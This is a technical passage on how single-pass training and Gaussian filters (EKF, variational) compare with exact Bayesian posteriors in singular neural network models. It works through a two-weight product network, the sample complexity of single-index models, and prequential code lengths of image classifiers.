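The EKF linearises the prediction ab at its current estimate, where the derivatives with respect to the two weights are (b, a). If the filter starts at the prior mean, a = b = 0, both derivatives are zero, so the gain is zero and the first example adds nothing to the precision. The same happens with every later example, so the filter ends the stream with its prior unchanged. By Ollivier's theorem, online natural gradient with a learning rate of 1/(t + 1) is the same algorithm, so it never moves either.

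If the true product is 2, the stuck filter predicts 0 forever and has an excess loss of 2 per example. If the true product is 0, the filter happened to start at the right answer, so its cumulative excess loss is zero, which is less than the exact posterior's.

Practitioners start from random weights, which in filter terms means centring the prior on a random draw. A network started this way learns, but it has a different problem.

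### False information from repeated linearisation

Each example adds to the precision a matrix with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), which gives no precision along the curve on which ab is constant. Suppose the filter processes one example at the estimate (1, 1) and the next at (2, 1). This move is plausible if the prior variance of a is much larger than that of b, because the filter then corrects its errors mostly by changing a. The first matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and the second has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). Each has determinant 0, but their sum, with rows (2, 3) and (3, 5), has determinant 1.

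The total is therefore invertible, and the filter now has information in every direction, although neither example could separate a from b. The error arises because the uninformative direction rotates from (1, −1) at the point (1, 1) to (2, −1) at (2, 1), so each example seems to measure the direction that the other did not.

For a stream of any length, the determinant of the total information is the sum of (aₛbₜ − aₜbₛ)² over all pairs of linearisation points. It is zero only if every point has the same ratio of a to b. A filter that starts at (1, 1) with equal prior variances keeps a equal to b and so creates no false information, but almost any other filter creates some.

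After 10,000 examples at each of the two points, a filter that started from a prior with unit variances gives a standard deviation of 0.022 for a and 0.014 for b. Even if the data fix the product at exactly 2, the exact posterior with standard Gaussian priors gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.49 on the branch where both are positive, and more data can't lower it. In a real stream from a fixed source, the estimates settle down, so the false precision grows more slowly than the genuine precision of the product. But the filter only adds information, so it never removes the false precision.

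Roboticists found the same error in simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot builds a map while estimating its own position and orientation on it. Julier and Uhlmann, in *A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building*, proved that a stationary vehicle with uncertain orientation, using a sensor that measures range and bearing, always produces an inconsistent map. The filter in their proof keeps the full covariance, so dropped correlations don't cause the error. When the vehicle observes a new landmark several times, the filter's variance for the vehicle's orientation falls, although observing a landmark at an unknown position gives no information about orientation. Simulations suggested that the result extends to moving vehicles, but the inconsistency became apparent only after several hundred updates.

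Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis call an estimator consistent if its errors average zero and have a covariance no larger than the one the filter computes, a definition that also suits the network. A robot has a true orientation, which an inconsistent filter can get wrong, but the network has no true ratio of a to b, and false certainty about the ratio doesn't harm predictions of ab. It does harm when later data depend on a or b separately, for instance if a new output reuses the weight a.

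One remedy in robotics is to compute derivatives at the first estimate of each quantity, which keeps the uninformative directions fixed. In the network, this would mean using the derivatives at (1, 1) for every example. The total information would remain singular, as it should, but the derivatives would become less accurate as the estimate moved away from (1, 1).

### Averaging the curvature over the Gaussian

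A variational filter uses the gradient and curvature averaged over its Gaussian, so it can learn at the origin even though both derivatives of the prediction vanish there. The one-step update of Jones and colleagues shows how. With a Gaussian of mean 0 and unit variances, and an observation y, the averaged gradient is zero and the averaged curvature matrix has rows (1, −y) and (−y, 1). The mean stays at the origin, and the precision matrix becomes

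rows (2, −y) and (−y, 2)

For y = 1, the covariance between a and b is now 1/3. Since both means are zero, this is also the filter's estimate of ab. The exact posterior mean of ab is 0.32, and the EKF's estimate remains 0.

The full-covariance filter stores its information about the product as a correlation. It fails if y is 2 or more in absolute value, because the new precision matrix is then no longer positive definite. With a true product of 0, this happens for about 1 in 22 first observations. Using averaged Fisher matrices instead of the true curvature avoids the failure, but it also removes the −y entries, through which the data enter.

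A diagonal filter does not track the correlation between a and b. It adds the variance of b to the precision of a and vice versa, so both precisions grow from 1 to 2, 2.5, 2.9 and so on, reaching about √(2t) after t examples. This update does not depend on y, so the filter becomes more certain that the product is 0 whatever its true value. This is correct when the true product is 0, but when it is 2, the filter still gives ab a standard deviation of 0.007 around 0 after 10,000 examples, whereas the EKF at least keeps its prior variance.

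Moving the starting mean slightly away from the origin solves this. If both weights start at 0.01 and each observation equals 2, the means at first grow by about 35% to 60% per example, and they are of order 1 after about 13 examples.

### The variational free energy at a singular point

A diagonal Gaussian is a poor picture of the posterior for a true product of 0, which has the shape of a cross with arms along both axes. Its free energy is nevertheless close to the exact one. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v for each weight, and data that sum to zero, the variational free energy exceeds the true function's loss by

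½nv² + v − 1 − log v

The first term is the expected excess loss, and the others are the KL divergence from the prior. The total is smallest near v = 1/√n, where it is about ½ log n − ½. For 100, 10,000 and a million examples, the minimum is 1.90, 4.12 and 6.41, while the exact free energy is 1.41, 3.15 and 5.10. The diagonal Gaussian gets the ½ log n term right and misses only the log log n term, so the gap grows very slowly.

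The diagonal filter, which updates on one example at a time, ends with v = 1/√(2n) instead, because it keeps the curvature it measured on early examples, when its variances were still large. For large n, this raises the variational free energy by only about 0.1.

Bhattacharya and colleagues prove the general version of this result for models in normal form, where the expected loss is a product of even powers of the parameters and the prior is a similar product times a smooth positive factor. They replace the random log-likelihood ratio with its expected value, which corresponds to S = 0 here. For any number of parameters, the best product distribution has an excess free energy of at most λ log n plus a constant. Their proof constructs a product distribution that is narrow in one parameter, with a width that shrinks as n grows, and wide in the others. In the two-weight model, the analogous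 Gaussian has variance 1/(n + 1) for a and 1 for b, and its excess free energy is exactly ½ log(n + 1).

For two parameters, they also show that no product distribution can do better than λ log n plus a constant. Their proof follows coordinate ascent, an algorithm that optimises one factor at a time. It converges to the same solution from any starting point, and when both parameters have the same exponent, their factors are equally narrow. When m = 2, every product distribution therefore misses the log log n term.

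The theorem depends on the normal form, and finding the coordinates that produce it is usually the hard part. In one of the paper's examples, the prediction is a·tanh(bu) and the true function is zero. Coordinate ascent gave the right order of free energy after a change of variables but not in the original weights. The change of variables acts on each weight separately, so it turns product distributions into product distributions. The failure therefore came from the computation or from a restriction on the factors, not from the independence assumption alone.

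### A Gaussian on a curve

If the true product is 2, the posterior runs along both branches of a hyperbola. The exact coefficient of log n is still ½, now with multiplicity 1, but Gaussians do worse than they did for the cross.

If a and b are independent, ab can stay close to 2 only if both weights have variances of order 1/n. Each weight then contributes ½ log n to the KL divergence, for a total of log n, as in a regular two-parameter model. A full-covariance Gaussian can stretch along the curve ab = 2, but the curve bends away from its tangent. At (√2, √2), moving a distance τ along the tangent changes the product by −τ²/2. The expected loss over n examples therefore stays bounded only if the Gaussian's width along the tangent is at most of order n^(−1/4). This direction adds ¼ log n to the KL divergence, on top of the ½ log n from the direction that the data determine.

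| True product | Exact posterior | Best full-covariance Gaussian | Best diagonal Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 2 | ½ | ¾ | 1 |

This is a second source of false certainty, separate from linearisation. After 10,000 examples, the best full-covariance Gaussian gives a − b a standard deviation of about 0.14. The exact standard deviation, on the branch where both weights are positive, is about 0.96 and doesn't shrink with more data. A filter with a Gaussian posterior must become increasingly precise along the curve, even if it computes every expectation exactly.

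Wei and Lau's *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) illustrates the same problem with the tanh model, whose posterior is still far from Gaussian at n = 5,000, even when the true weights are not at a singular point. The paper defines a variational coefficient, λ_vfe, as the multiplier of log n in the lowest free energy that a chosen family of distributions can reach. This coefficient is never below λ, and the gap between the variational and exact free energies grows roughly as (λ_vfe − λ) log n.

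In larger models, λ can be much smaller than in a regular model with the same number of weights. For a network with 280 tanh units and 560 weights, Wei and Lau give λ = 8.36 when the true function is zero. A regular model with 560 weights would have λ = 280.

They propose learning the change of variables that brings the posterior into normal form. An invertible neural network transforms a simple starting distribution into an approximate posterior. The starting distribution is a product of generalised gamma densities, which match the normal form, instead of the usual Gaussian. If the invertible network could represent the ideal change of variables and the multiplicity were 1, the gap would stay bounded as n grows, at least for the expected log-likelihood. They tested the method on models with 14 to 560 weights. When the invertible network was small, the gamma start reached a clearly lower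 free energy than the Gaussian start on linear and ReLU networks. On tanh networks the Gaussian start was sometimes better, and the differences shrank as the invertible network became more expressive.

### Shrinkage and prediction

For the exact posterior, λ governs both free energy and prediction error. Wei and Lau point out that this does not hold for variational approximations, so a second coefficient, λ_vge, describes their prediction error. The two-weight model shows how far the two coefficients can differ.

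It is the smallest case of matrix factorisation, which approximates a matrix by the product of two others. Nakajima and Sugiyama (2011), in *Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Matrix Factorization*, give bounds on the variational estimate of the product in this setting. With flat priors on a and b, and n observations that average ȳ, the estimate is

ȳ · (1 − 1/(nȳ²)) if |ȳ| is above 1/√n, and 0 otherwise

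Statisticians call this positive-part James–Stein shrinkage. With 10,000 observations the standard error of ȳ is 0.01, so an average of 0.02 gives an estimate of 0.015 and an average of 0.008 gives 0. The shrinkage comes from the same term that let the diagonal filter learn at the origin. The precision of a contains n times the mean of b² under the Gaussian. That mean is the squared mean of b plus its variance, and the variance adds precision that pulls a towards zero. Maximising the posterior density with flat priors would give ȳ.

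Nakajima and Sugiyama call this effect model-induced regularisation because it arises from the redundant weights, not from the prior. Their theorem covers matrices of any size, but it assumes that every entry is observed and that the columns of the factors are independent under the approximate posterior. It sharpens an earlier asymptotic result from Nakajima and Watanabe's *Variational Bayes solution of linear neural networks and its generalization performance* (2007).

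When the true product is 0, the approximation's expected excess loss, averaged over datasets, is about 0.17/n, so λ_vge is 0.17 while λ_vfe is ½. The exact posterior's expected excess loss is ½/n to leading order, so the approximation predicts better than the posterior it approximates. When the true product is 2, λ_vge is ½, the same as for the exact posterior, although λ_vfe is 1. But when the true product is two standard errors from 0, the approximation's expected excess loss is about 0.73/n, which is worse than the 0.5/n from using ȳ.

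The prediction-error coefficient λ_vge can exceed the free-energy coefficient λ_vfe. Wei and Lau report that Nakajima and Watanabe found such cases in linear networks, depending on the input and output dimensions, the number of hidden units and the rank of the true function. In these cases, a variational method can have a small free-energy gap and still predict badly. In Wei and Lau's own tanh experiments, the family with the lower free energy sometimes had the higher test loss. Neither coefficient, measured on a variational approximation, reliably estimates λ.

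### Plateaus and natural gradient

When the true product c isn't 0, the origin is a saddle point of the loss. Training can slow down near such points and produce a plateau, a long stretch where the loss barely falls. The gradient of the expected loss is (ab − c)·(b, a), which shrinks as the weights approach the origin. With c = 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, ordinary gradient descent on the expected loss takes about 130 steps to go from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1).

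Natural gradient divides by the Fisher matrix, which shrinks even faster. Within the one direction that the data determine, a step with learning rate η is

η (c − ab) · (b, a) / (a² + b²)

To first order, this step changes the product ab by η(c − ab) wherever the weights are, so learning does not slow down. Near the origin, however, the step becomes so long that the first-order estimate fails. With η = 1, a step from (0.1, 0.1) leads to about (10.05, 10.05), where the product is about 101 instead of the target of 2.

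The EKF avoids this because its prior adds to the precision, which damps the updates. Starting from (0.1, 0.1) with unit prior variances, and with four observations of exactly 2, its successive estimates of the product are 0.09, 0.59, 1.50 and 1.79. Examples near the origin add almost no information, so the filter can still move quickly once it leaves that region.

Some starting points lead into the saddle at (0, 0). Suppose the filter starts at (1, 1) with equal prior variances and the true product is −1. The filter keeps the weights equal, so their product can't be negative. With noiseless observations, both weights go from 1 to 0.33, 0.22 and 0.15, and continue towards 0. Even a tiny difference between the starting weights breaks this pattern. A starting difference of 0.02 soon almost doubles with each example and reaches 1 after about seven examples.

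Networks with several hidden units have regions of this kind, where two units compute the same thing or a unit has no effect on the output. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari showed in 2000 that a critical point of a smaller network becomes a line of critical points in a network with one more unit, and that parts of such a line can be saddles. In 2008, Florent Cousseau, Tomoko Ozeki and Amari analysed training near such a region when the true function lies in it. Ordinary gradient descent spent a long time on a plateau, while natural gradient converged quickly to the true parameters. They had to change coordinates for the analysis because the inverse Fisher matrix diverges in the region.

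In 2018, Amari and colleagues argued that regions where different weights give the same function cause little trouble in large networks. In the smallest singular networks, part of such a region attracts the weights and another part repels them, so training is drawn in and takes a long time to escape. They found that with many units, interactions between the units remove the attracting part. This would explain why singularities don't severely slow training in large networks, even without natural gradient.

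That argument is about training speed and doesn't show that a network is regular. In the two-weight model, a random start avoids the origin with probability one, but the Fisher matrix stays singular, and a Gaussian filter still accumulates precision that doesn't come from the data.

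## Does a single pass learn as much from each example as the exact posterior would?

The filters in the two-weight network ended with wrong distributions over the weights, but a wrong distribution can still predict well. We can therefore compare a training run with the exact posterior through its predictions. If the run follows the exact sequence of posteriors, three things hold:

- Its predictions after t examples don't depend on the order of those examples.
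- Its expected loss on fresh data after t examples equals that of the exact posterior.
- Its total loss on the stream, with each example's loss measured before the update, equals the free energy.

A run can satisfy one of these conditions and fail the others. For example, the EKF that starts at the origin of the two-weight network is unaffected by the order of the examples because it never learns. Equality with the free energy is the most demanding condition. A learner that met it on every possible dataset would have to make exactly the Bayesian predictions, because each prediction is the ratio of two successive joint probabilities. Equality on a single dataset doesn't guarantee this, because two different learners can have the same total loss.

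### Shuffling the examples

In the running-mean example, the exact learner's total loss on the observations 2, 4 and 3 is 7.8 nats (natural-log units) in any order, and gradient descent with step size 1/(t + 1) always ends at the same estimate. But if gradient descent predicts each observation from its current estimate with unit noise, its total loss ranges from 9.5 nats for the order 2, 3, 4 to 11.3 nats for the order 4, 3, 2. A test of order effects therefore has to include the predictions made during training as well as the final weights.

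*Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (2026), which studies networks that predict from a growing list of examples, measures this dependence on order. It multiplies a learner's successive predictions to get the joint probability of a sequence, averages that probability over all orders, and computes the KL divergence from the original distribution to the averaged one. If the divergence is zero, the learner is exchangeable and makes the predictions of some Bayesian model. In the running-mean example, the loss averages 10.39 over the six orders, and the averaged probability has a loss of 10.17. Averaging can't raise the expected loss if the data source is exchangeable, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. But 10.17 is still far above the exact posterior's loss of 7.8, so a learner can be invariant to order without matching the posterior of the intended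 model.

*Implicitly Bayesian Prediction Rules in Deep Learning* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2024) proposes a measure of how close a prediction rule is to some Bayesian model and applies it to several strategies. It also proves that, in adversarial betting, an opponent can easily exploit an agent whose rule is not implicitly Bayesian. In the running-mean example, the point-prediction rule gives the order 2, 3, 4 a probability density about six times that of the order 4, 3, 2. An opponent who knows that the two orders are equally likely could profit from those odds.

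Ordinary SGD on a neural network depends on order even in its final weights. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) traces this to the fact that each update changes the point at which SGD computes the next gradient. Let examples A and B have gradients g_A and g_B and curvature matrices H_A and H_B at the current weights. To second order in the learning rate η, processing A and then B instead of B and then A changes the weights by

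η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Suppose both weights of the product network start at 1, η is 0.1, and the two observations are 2 and 0. If 2 comes first, both weights end at 0.967 and the predicted product is 0.93. If 0 comes first, they end at 1.007 and the product is 1.01. According to the formula, each weight ends 0.04 lower when 2 comes first, which is correct to two decimal places.

*The Order Is The Message* adds that the order of examples does not affect the final solution if the loss is convex. This holds only for runs that converge, and the running mean with a constant step does not converge even though its loss is convex.

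The order of the data matters less as updates become more accurate. *Streaming Bayes GFlowNets* (2024) trains networks to sample from posteriors over structured objects, such as evolutionary trees, and updates them when new datasets arrive. The distribution after two updates depended on which dataset came first when the first network was poorly trained, but the order made almost no difference when both updates were accurate.

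Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, measured a related effect on image classifiers. At several points in the stream, they trained one network from scratch on all the examples so far and another on the same examples starting from its earlier weights. An exact posterior would be the same in both cases. On CIFAR-100, the networks trained from scratch predicted the following examples better, even after extensive tuning of the networks that started from earlier weights. The likely cause is the warm-starting problem, in which a network that first trains on part of a dataset generalises worse than one that trains on all of it from the start.

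The effect varies across datasets. With one architecture, the best sequential run had a test error of 32.0% on CIFAR-100, against 28.1% for ordinary training on the whole dataset, but on CIFAR-10 the sequential run did better, with 5.8% against 6.9%. These runs revisited old data, so the result concerns the influence of a network's history and doesn't isolate the harm from training in a single pass.

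A learner whose result depends on the order of the examples can still have a Bayesian interpretation under a different model, as constant-step gradient descent does for a drifting mean. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) extends this approach by treating online gradient descent as a predictive rule and deriving Bayesian uncertainty for it without an explicit prior or likelihood. That uncertainty comes from the algorithm's implicit model and need not match the posterior for the network and its prior.

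### Finding one hidden direction

The clearest evidence on error after t examples comes from a problem with one unknown direction, a unit vector v. Each input z is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the output is f(z·v) plus noise, where f is a known function. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) analyses a learner that keeps an estimate w of v. For each fresh example, the learner takes one gradient step on the squared error and rescales w to length one.

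The expected loss depends only on the correlation m = w·v. A random starting direction has a correlation of about 1/√d, which is 0.03 for d = 1,000. The information exponent k is the degree of the first non-constant term in the Taylor expansion of the expected loss around m = 0. For Gaussian inputs, the expected loss is

constant − 2 Σⱼ uⱼ² mʲ

where uⱼ is the size of the component of f along the j-th Hermite polynomial. These polynomials begin with 1, x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x (up to scaling) and are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian. The information exponent is therefore the lowest degree, other than zero, that appears in f. It is 1 for the sigmoid and for ReLU, and 2 for x² and |x|. The function x³ has exponent 1 because it contains a multiple of x, but x³ − 3x has exponent 3.

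With step size δ/d, each example raises the correlation by an average of about

(δ/d) · c · m^(k−1)

for some constant c. If k = 1, the size of this increase doesn't depend on m. If k = 3, it is proportional to m², which is only 0.001 at the start for d = 1,000. Solving the recursion from m = 1/√d shows that the learner needs about d^(k/2)/δ examples to reach a correlation that doesn't shrink with d, for k of 3 or more.

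The step size δ can't be large, because the random part of the gradients also moves the correlation m. After T examples, this random movement adds up to about δ√T/d. It must not exceed the initial correlation of 1/√d, so δ can be at most about √(d/T). Substituting this largest δ into T = d^(k/2)/δ gives T = d^(k−1).

For d = 1,000 and k = 3, the step size δ has to be about 0.03, and the learner needs about a million examples. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that d^(k−1) examples are enough, up to a factor of about (log d)², and that no smaller power of d suffices for step sizes in the corresponding range. If they only require δ to stay bounded, their lower bound drops to d^(k/2), or about 32,000 examples.

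By contrast, *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) notes that a number of examples proportional to d is enough to determine the direction. An exact posterior would therefore find it after a few thousand examples. At 10,000 examples, it would be concentrated near v, while the SGD learner would still predict little better than at the start.

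The long search also raises the cumulative loss. Suppose f is x³ − 3x scaled to variance 1, and the noise has variance 1. A learner whose direction is uncorrelated with v has a loss about 1 nat per example higher than the true function's, which adds up to roughly a million nats during its search. Laplace's approximation gives a total excess of about 4,500 nats for the exact posterior over the same million examples.

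Once the learner has found the direction, progress is fast. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that going from a moderate correlation to nearly 1 takes a number of examples proportional to d for every k, so if k is at least 2, the search uses almost all the data. In their simulations with d = 3,000 and f(x) = x³ − 3x, they used 90 million examples for runs from random starts, which left the search phase at widely different times. Runs that started at a correlation of 0.5 all followed nearly the same curve and converged with 1.5 million examples or fewer. A warm start also protected the one-pass Gaussian posterior in regression models, but from an overshooting step rather than a nearly flat loss.

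This failure is severe, but the problem is artificial. The inputs have no structure that could reveal the direction, and the learner has one neuron and knows f. Most common activation functions also have k = 1. For those functions, SGD and the exact posterior both need a number of examples roughly proportional to d, and these theorems don't determine the ratio between them.

### Using a batch twice

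The learner wastes information because each label enters the gradient only linearly. With y = z³ − 3z, where z now stands for the input's component along v, the label is uncorrelated with z, since E[yz] = 3 − 3 = 0. A nonlinear function of the label can still be correlated with z. For example,

E[y³z] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324

Cubing the labels would reveal the direction almost immediately. The exact posterior depends on the full likelihood of each label, so it includes this information.

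Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, prove that gradient descent can obtain such nonlinear functions by using the same batch twice. For each example in the batch, the first step adds a multiple of the label y times the input to the weights. When the same input returns, its product with the new weights contains a term proportional to y. The activation function is nonlinear, so the second gradient contains higher powers of y. A fresh example doesn't have this effect, because its label hasn't influenced the weights.

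In the experiment, the inputs had 5,000 dimensions and the batch had 15,000 examples. For x³ − 3x, gradient descent that used the same batch at every step reached a clearly non-zero correlation after two steps. Gradient descent that used a fresh batch at every step learned nothing, although it processed more distinct examples. Both methods learned for tanh, which has k = 1, and neither learned for the fourth Hermite polynomial.

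The fourth Hermite polynomial is even, so z and −z give the same label, and no transformation of the label can be correlated with z. Dandi and colleagues show that gradient descent cannot learn such directions in any fixed number of steps. It can learn other directions in two steps if some polynomial function of the label is linearly correlated with the direction.

| Method, for d = 1,000 and f(x) = x³ − 3x | Order of magnitude | Examples, ignoring constants and logarithms |
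|---|---|---|
| Online SGD, one pass | d² | 1,000,000 |
| One pass with a smoothed loss | d^(3/2) | 32,000 |
| Gradient descent on a reused batch | d | 1,000 |
| Exact posterior | d | 1,000 |

The second row uses a smoothed loss, which Damian and colleagues introduced in 2023. The third row covers only reaching a correlation that doesn't vanish as d grows, which is a weaker goal than matching the posterior's error. The theorem also keeps the network's second layer fixed and assumes Gaussian inputs and a batch size proportional to d. It is strong evidence that reusing examples can remove the extra powers of d, but not that one more pass would help a large network by a comparable factor.

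It is less clear whether a more elaborate one-pass filter would avoid the problem. The EKF also multiplies each new label by a gain that doesn't depend on that label, so a full covariance matrix alone doesn't provide the missing nonlinearity. Repeated updates on one example would provide it if the filter also limited how far they could move its Gaussian. The theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues covers only plain SGD, so extending it to these filters is plausible but unproved.

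Reusing examples can't close every gap between efficient algorithms and the exact posterior. Damian and colleagues define a generative exponent k*, which is in effect the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. It is 1 for x³ − 3x, as the calculation with y³ shows. When k* is above 2, they prove that two broad classes of efficient algorithms need at least about d^(k*/2) examples, although about d examples are enough to determine the direction. With k* = 4 and d = 1,000, the bound is about a million examples. They also construct smooth functions with arbitrarily large k*. These results don't rule out every efficient algorithm, but they suggest that following the exact posterior can be computationally infeasible even with unlimited passes.

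*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that strong label noise can also open large gaps, even when the generative exponent is favourable. The same mechanism makes it hard for networks with several hidden units to learn distinct features.

### Unbiased gradients and slow learning

Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, argues that there is no reason to expect Bayesian methods to improve calibration or reduce overfitting in single-pass training, because both target the test loss. In one pass, each new example is independent of the current weights, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the true test loss. Bayesian averaging minimises the expected test loss under the posterior. Once a second pass begins, the weights already depend on the example, and the network can start to memorise it. Aitchison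 cites the good calibration of the pre-trained GPT-4 on next-token predictions as consistent with his argument.

The argument is sound for the objective, but it leaves open how many examples SGD needs to get close to the minimum. In the hidden-direction problem, every gradient is unbiased and online SGD doesn't overfit, yet it needs about a thousand times more data than the posterior. On a second pass, the weights depend on the labels, which makes overfitting possible but also allows SGD to find the direction from a reused batch. Aitchison reports no experiments, and he accepts that faster optimisers may become more useful when each example gets only one update.

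### Code lengths of image classifiers

A learner's cumulative loss is also the length of a code for the labels. If a sender and a receiver have the same inputs and use the same learning algorithm, the sender can transmit each label in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the current network gives that label. Both then train on the label before moving to the next one. Statisticians call this a prequential code. The sender never transmits the weights, because the receiver can reproduce them.

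*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compared this code with a variational code, whose length is the variational free energy of a diagonal Gaussian. Bornschein and colleagues later shortened the prequential code by training continuously and replaying old examples. The table gives code lengths in thousands of bits for 60,000 MNIST labels and 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels.

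| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every class | 199 | 166 |
| Variational, diagonal Gaussian | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential, Blier and Ollivier | 4.1 | 45.3 |
| Prequential with replay, Bornschein and colleagues | 3.0 | 31.9 |

These figures don't show whether a network's cumulative loss equals its free energy, because nobody can compute the exact free energy of such a network. The variational length is only an upper bound on the free energy of its own model, which it exceeds by the KL divergence from the Gaussian to the true posterior. The figures also come from different architectures, because the variational code did best with small networks and the prequential code with deep ones.

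Blier and Ollivier suggest that the variational result may have been poor because the optimisation was imperfect or the diagonal Gaussian was too far from the posterior. The exact Bayesian code could also be longer than the prequential one, in which case ordinary training would predict the stream better than exact inference with the assumed prior. Blier and Ollivier consider the prior an unlikely cause, because several Gaussian priors and a conjugate one gave similar results. For regular models under strong assumptions, the lengths of the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all include the usual (d/2) log n penalty and differ by a bounded amount, but networks don't satisfy those assumptions.

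The prequential learners in these experiments also made more than one pass over the data. Blier and Ollivier divided the data into blocks and, before each block, trained a new network on all the earlier data. Bornschein and colleagues kept one network and, at each step, trained it on the new examples and on examples from several replay streams. Each stream reads the data in order and occasionally jumps back to the beginning. If the chance of a jump after t examples is 1/t, the replayed examples are spread evenly over the past.

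On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, replaying from a smaller memory of old examples raised the cumulative loss, making the codes substantially longer. A buffer that kept the most recent examples did better than one that kept a random selection, probably because the random method never replayed some examples at all. These results suggest that the networks hadn't learned everything they could from an example after one use. Even the full-covariance EKF, a far more elaborate optimiser, improved with repeated passes.

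Replay also takes more computation, so comparing methods at equal t is different from comparing them at equal compute. Bornschein and colleagues ran 250 random hyperparameter settings for each method on the smaller datasets and reported the best result at each compute budget. Continuous training with full replay gave the shortest codes over most of the range of budgets. Choosing the best of 250 settings adds only about 8 bits to a code, so selection doesn't explain the improvement.

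A network that predicts well after t examples can still have a long code, because the code length is the sum of its losses on all the examples up to t. In one of Blier and Ollivier's runs on CIFAR-10, a large network encoded new labels more briefly than the uniform code after about 1,000 examples, but its total code length only fell below the uniform code's after about 5,000. Bornschein and colleagues built a dataset from coloured images in which only the red channel determined the label. After training on 100,000 examples, networks that received one, two or three channels had similar test losses. But the networks with irrelevant channels had accumulated hundreds of extra nats during roughly the first 2,000 examples, and that difference remained in the total.

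The total does guard against memorisation. A network can fit random labels perfectly if it sees them repeatedly, but Blier and Ollivier prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−c), no code for n random labels with K classes is shorter than n log₂ K − c − 1 bits. A learner that must predict each label before training on it therefore can't compress random labels, however many times it replays earlier ones.

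### What the area under a loss curve measures

The prequential total minus the final network's loss on the same data is the excess loss the learner incurred while learning. For independent examples, this is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. Blier and Ollivier interpreted it as the information that training put into the weights, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses it to estimate a model's code length.

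If a learner's excess loss were λ/t at every example t, a model with λ = 50 would accumulate about 490 nats of excess loss over 10,000 examples. The area between its loss curve and its final loss would be about 440 nats, because the final network still has an excess loss of 0.005 nats per example. The area therefore slightly underestimates the total excess loss, even for a learner that improves at the Bayesian rate.

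*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives the interpretation a formal basis by proving that the prequential regret, the learner's excess cumulative loss, is an upper bound on a description length for the trained parameters. The paper measures this length relative to the distribution of weights that the training algorithm produces on the given inputs, whereas the free energy is defined relative to a prior chosen before training. A short code for the weights of an SGD run therefore doesn't show that the run had the same regret as the exact posterior.

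### Training speed as evidence for a model

The total loss might rank models correctly even if it doesn't equal the free energy. Lyle and colleagues tested this by summing the training losses of networks trained with SGD. The sums predicted both a network's final test accuracy and the weight it received in a linear combination of the trained networks. This is evidence that fast learners tend to generalise well, but it doesn't show that the sums are close to any free energy.

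The proof of an exact link for linear models uses a different procedure from single-pass SGD. For each example, the procedure draws starting weights from the prior and runs gradient descent to convergence on all the earlier examples. In a linear model without noise, the result is an exact sample from the posterior. Predicting with single samples overstates the free energy on average, but averaging the probabilities from several samples before taking the logarithm narrows the gap. Single-pass SGD doesn't converge on the earlier data, so the proof doesn't cover an ordinary run with an arbitrary step schedule, even for a linear model.

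*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) shows that widening the prior can sharply lower a model's marginal likelihood while hardly changing its predictions. This problem would remain even if the total were exact. In the running-mean model, suppose 100 observations average 0. The free energy exceeds the loss of the best parameter by 2.3 nats with a prior variance of 1 and by 6.9 nats with a prior variance of 10,000, but both models predict the next observation almost identically. The paper also constructs a model with a narrow prior in the wrong place that fits the data poorly but has a higher marginal likelihood than a model with good predictions.

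*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* describes the debate over the marginal likelihood as far from settled. In defence of the marginal likelihood, it cites PAC-Bayesian theorems, which give performance guarantees on new data for a model with a high marginal likelihood. The guarantees apply when the learner uses the correct posterior, so they don't extend to a single-pass run unless its predictions are close to the posterior's.

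## Can equilibrium formulas describe a single-pass training run?

In the hidden-direction problem, SGD needed roughly a thousand times more examples than the exact posterior. Researchers still apply equilibrium formulas, such as λ/n for prediction error, to networks trained with SGD. They justify this in three ways. First, a training run may act as a Bayesian filter, so that the formulas hold after t examples with n = t. Second, SGD may settle into a long-run distribution that resembles a posterior. Third, the formulas may only need to describe a posterior around the weights that training has reached, however it reached them.

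### An effective sample size

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the looser version of the filter argument, in which n only has to grow with t, to reason about two competing solutions. Suppose the complex solution has a learning coefficient higher by Δλ and a loss lower by ΔL. If the smaller terms in the free energy cancel, the posterior has more probability near the simple solution as long as

n / log n < Δλ / ΔL

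With Δλ = 10 and ΔL = 0.001, the preferred solution changes at about n = 117,000. The concern is that training might stay for a while at a simple solution its designers did not intend. How long it would stay depends on which n corresponds to step t.

Estimating a mean with a constant step η shows that n = t can be badly wrong. Each step multiplies the old error by 1 − η and adds η times fresh noise of variance 1, so the variance V of the error settles where

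V = (1 − η)²V + η², which gives V = η/(2 − η)

The excess loss is half of this, η/(2(2 − η)). A plain average of n examples has an excess loss of 1/(2n), so the two losses are equal when n = (2 − η)/η. For η = 0.01, the excess loss stops falling at 0.0025, the same as for a plain average of 199 examples, no matter how long the stream is.

This is about twice 1/η = 100, the total weight of the data in the matching fading-memory filter. The filter is designed for a drifting mean, so it computes a variance of 0.01, while the actual variance around a fixed mean is 0.005.

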